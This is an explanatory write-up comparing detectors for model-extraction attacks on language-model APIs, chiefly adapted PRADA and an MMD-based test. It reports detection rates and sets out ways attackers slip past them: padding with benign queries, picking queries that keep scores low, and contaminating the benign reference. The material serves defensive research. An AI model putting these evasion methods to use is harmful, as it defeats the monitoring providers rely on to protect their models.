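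The image detectors PRADA and SEAT both failed. Under its original protocol, SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers. Liu, Guo and Dong conclude that SEAT's pattern of visually similar pairs doesn't carry over directly to text.

### An adapted version with a benign range

Liu, Guo and Dong adapted PRADA for their main comparison. Their version computes statistics of nearest-neighbour distances in a window of 1,500 queries. It learns the range of scores that benign windows produce and raises an alarm when a new window's score falls above or below that range. Some test windows contained only attack queries, and others mixed attack and benign queries, as might happen when an attacker pads a stream or the provider pools several accounts.

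On average, this version caught 77.8% of the pure attacker windows and flagged 7.3% of the benign ones. When attack queries made up a tenth of the window, it caught 25.4%, and at a twentieth it caught 18.9%. The averages conceal large differences between pairs:

| Attack | Benign queries | Benign windows flagged | 10% attack queries | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeaeQ | Complete film reviews | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
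| BERT-API, random words | Yes/no questions | 3% | 26% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Model Leeching | SQuAD questions | 3% | 0% | 92% | 57% | 95% |
| BERT-API, Wikipedia sentences | Film-review sentences | 7% | 48% | 69% | 0% | 100% |
| BERT-API, random words | Sentence pairs | 7% | 5% | 3% | 77% | 21% |
| MeaeQ | Film-review sentences | 1% | 14% | 33% | 36% | 0% |
| MeaeQ | News stories | 41% | 32% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
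| Average of all fourteen pairs | | 7% | 25% | 58% | 66% | 78% |

PRADA caught every window containing only attack queries in nine of the fourteen pairs, and none in one pair. Its average detection rate at low shares of attack traffic depends heavily on the complete film reviews, where it caught every window even when only 5% of the queries were attacks. Without that pair, the average falls from 25.4% to 19.6% when 10% of the queries are attacks, and from 18.9% to 12.6% when 5% are.

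On news stories, PRADA flagged benign windows four times as often as attacker windows. News agencies distribute the same story in several near-identical versions, which could make the nearest-neighbour distances erratic. SEAT, which also depends on close pairs, flagged 44% of the benign news windows.

A larger share of attack queries sometimes made detection worse. When the attacker's Wikipedia sentences were mixed with film-review sentences, PRADA flagged 69% of windows with a quarter attack queries, none with half, and all with only attack queries. This is likely because PRADA flags scores on either side of the benign range. If a small share of attack queries pushes the score below that range and a pure attack pushes it above, some mixture in between must score within it.

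Two tight groups of distances have a lower $W$ when split 90 to 10 than when split evenly, and a single normal group has a higher $W$ than either. An attacker who found the right mixture for the film-review classifier could therefore pass the test with one benign sentence for every useful one, compared with the 3 to 10 extra queries that Juuti and colleagues estimated for images.

PRADA had the lowest detection rate of the seven methods compared, averaging 49.3% over the five shares of attack traffic, from 5% to 100%. Part of the gap comes from its stricter operating point, since only one method raised fewer false alarms and the other five flagged 12% to 17% of benign windows. Balanced accuracy accounts for false alarms by averaging the detection rate with the share of benign windows that pass. PRADA still came last on this measure at 71.0%, but only about 1 percentage point behind the next-lowest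 method, CAP. CAP is an odd comparison because its designers built it to alter a model's answers, not to detect attackers.

### Is it still a normality test?

Flagging windows on either side of the benign range raised PRADA's average detection rate by 30.4 percentage points. The average would have been roughly 19% with a one-sided rule, which flags only deviations in the direction that PRADA's design assumes for attacks. Many of the windows that the adapted detector flags therefore deviate in the opposite direction from Jacobian augmentation.

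Under the two-sided rule, an alarm means that a window's $W$ differs from those of past customers, whereas in the original PRADA it means that the distances are far from normal. Suppose benign windows have a $W$ between 0.88 and 0.93 because customers repeat templates, and an attacker's varied questions have a $W$ of 0.99. The original PRADA would rate the attacker as the least suspicious client, because its distances are closest to normal. The adapted version would raise an alarm because 0.99 is above the benign range.

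It is also unclear whether the adapted score is $W$. In their implementation notes, Liu, Guo and Dong call it "nearest-neighbor distance statistics", which could also describe an average distance. An average would respond to how tightly a client's queries cluster, which $W$ ignores. The 77.8% is therefore evidence that the spacing of text queries carries some information about extraction, but it doesn't show that a normality test would detect that information.

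### Comparing a stream with benign traffic

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong propose uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two samples lie as whole distributions. For queries $x, x'$ from the new window and $y, y'$ from past benign traffic, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The kernel $k$ is a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel. If the new queries resemble each other more than they resemble benign traffic, the result is positive. PRADA scores a window only by the spacing of its queries, so 1,500 chemistry questions and 1,500 cooking questions with the same spacing get the same score. MMD separates them because they lie in different parts of the embedding space. However,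 MMD requires the owner to have a trustworthy collection of benign queries, whereas the original PRADA needs only a threshold.

Liu, Guo and Dong compared each window with 20 batches of benign queries, averaged the 20 scores and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 1,000 comparisons between benign batches. MMD caught 100% of windows made up entirely of attack queries and flagged 0.3% of benign windows. It caught 93.7% of windows in which a tenth of the queries were attacks and 59.0% of those in which a twentieth were. If one window in a hundred were all attack queries and the rest were all benign, about 77% of MMD's alarms would be correct, compared with about 10% for the adapted PRADA.

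In a test on film-review sentences, an attacker who chose MeaeQ queries to keep the MMD score low reduced detection from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of the window. However, the substitute model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%, and MMD still flagged every window with at least 10% attack queries. The adapted PRADA detected none of the windows made up entirely of ordinary MeaeQ queries on this task, so an attacker would not have needed to evade it.

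MMD needs many queries to work well. In a check on five of the pairs, where a tenth of the queries in each window were attack queries, it detected 93.6% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 4.8% of windows of 100. PRADA was designed to start testing after about 100 queries, so part of MMD's advantage comes from waiting longer. This doesn't explain the gap between the two in the main comparison, because the adapted PRADA also received 1,500 queries.

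The benign reference is MMD's main weakness. Liu, Guo and Dong mixed attack queries into it and recalculated the threshold:

| Attack queries in the reference | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries caught | Windows with 10% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When attack queries make up a tenth of the reference, a window with the same share looks normal and a clean window looks abnormal. Windows containing only attack queries still always raised an alarm, but nearly all honest windows did too. The adapted PRADA learns its range from the same benign queries, so contamination could also distort it, though Liu, Guo and Dong report the effect only for MMD.

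Benign traffic can also change without any attack. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* ran MMD on successive weeks of real chat and found a false alarm rate of 11.6%, although the threshold was meant to allow only 1%.

### How far the text results reach

In twelve of the fourteen pairs, the attack queries derive from Wikipedia and the benign ones from a different kind of text, such as film reviews or quiz questions. A detector can score well on these pairs by telling the sources apart. That difference would disappear if an attacker collected film reviews, and a customer who ran Wikipedia sentences through a sentiment classifier would look like an attacker. Detection was harder when the sources were more alike. When attack queries made up a twentieth of the traffic, MMD caught 94.7% of the MeaeQ windows for film-review sentences but only 4.0% of the BERT-API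 windows that mixed Wikipedia sentences with SQuAD questions, which people wrote about Wikipedia articles.

Model Leeching avoids this problem because the attack and benign questions come from the same dataset. But the attack questions differ mainly in the template around them, and legitimate software also puts its users' questions in templates. None of the benign sets includes queries from such software. Only the medical set comes from a log of real chatbot users, and the rest are research datasets.

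The evidence is also weaker than the number of windows suggests. Each pair has 50 benign windows for each of three random seeds, but the windows for one seed come from the same pool of queries. PRADA's false positive rate on news stories had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between seeds, whereas 50 independent windows would give about 7. Mahalanobis, another method, had an average false positive rate of 33.3% on the medical questions, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, as would happen if it flagged every benign window for one seed and none for the other two. Small differences between methods, such as the one-point gap in balanced accuracy between PRADA and CAP, could easily come from the choice of seeds.

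The experiment was also offline. Liu, Guo and Dong assembled windows from stored queries, so their results don't show how early in a conversation history either method would detect an attack, or how it would perform when a customer's interests change. They note that a working service could also use timestamps, account details and rate limits, which they left out.

### What providers report

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* states that providers have long flagged individual accounts with unusual queries. It cites the papers on PRADA, SEAT and HODA, but these propose detection methods and don't document what any provider runs.

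Anthropic reports that it attributed a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax through request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. This evidence doesn't include a distance test, but attribution is a separate task from detection, so Anthropic may still use one elsewhere in its monitoring. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A detector that keeps a separate record for each model would have had to start again on that traffic.

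The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved more than 151 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, which the company linked because they all used one fixed prompt. A long shared prompt pulls the embeddings of all the queries closer together. If it shortens every distance by about the same factor, $W$ stays the same and PRADA cannot detect the shared prompt, whereas a simple search for the repeated text would find every account.
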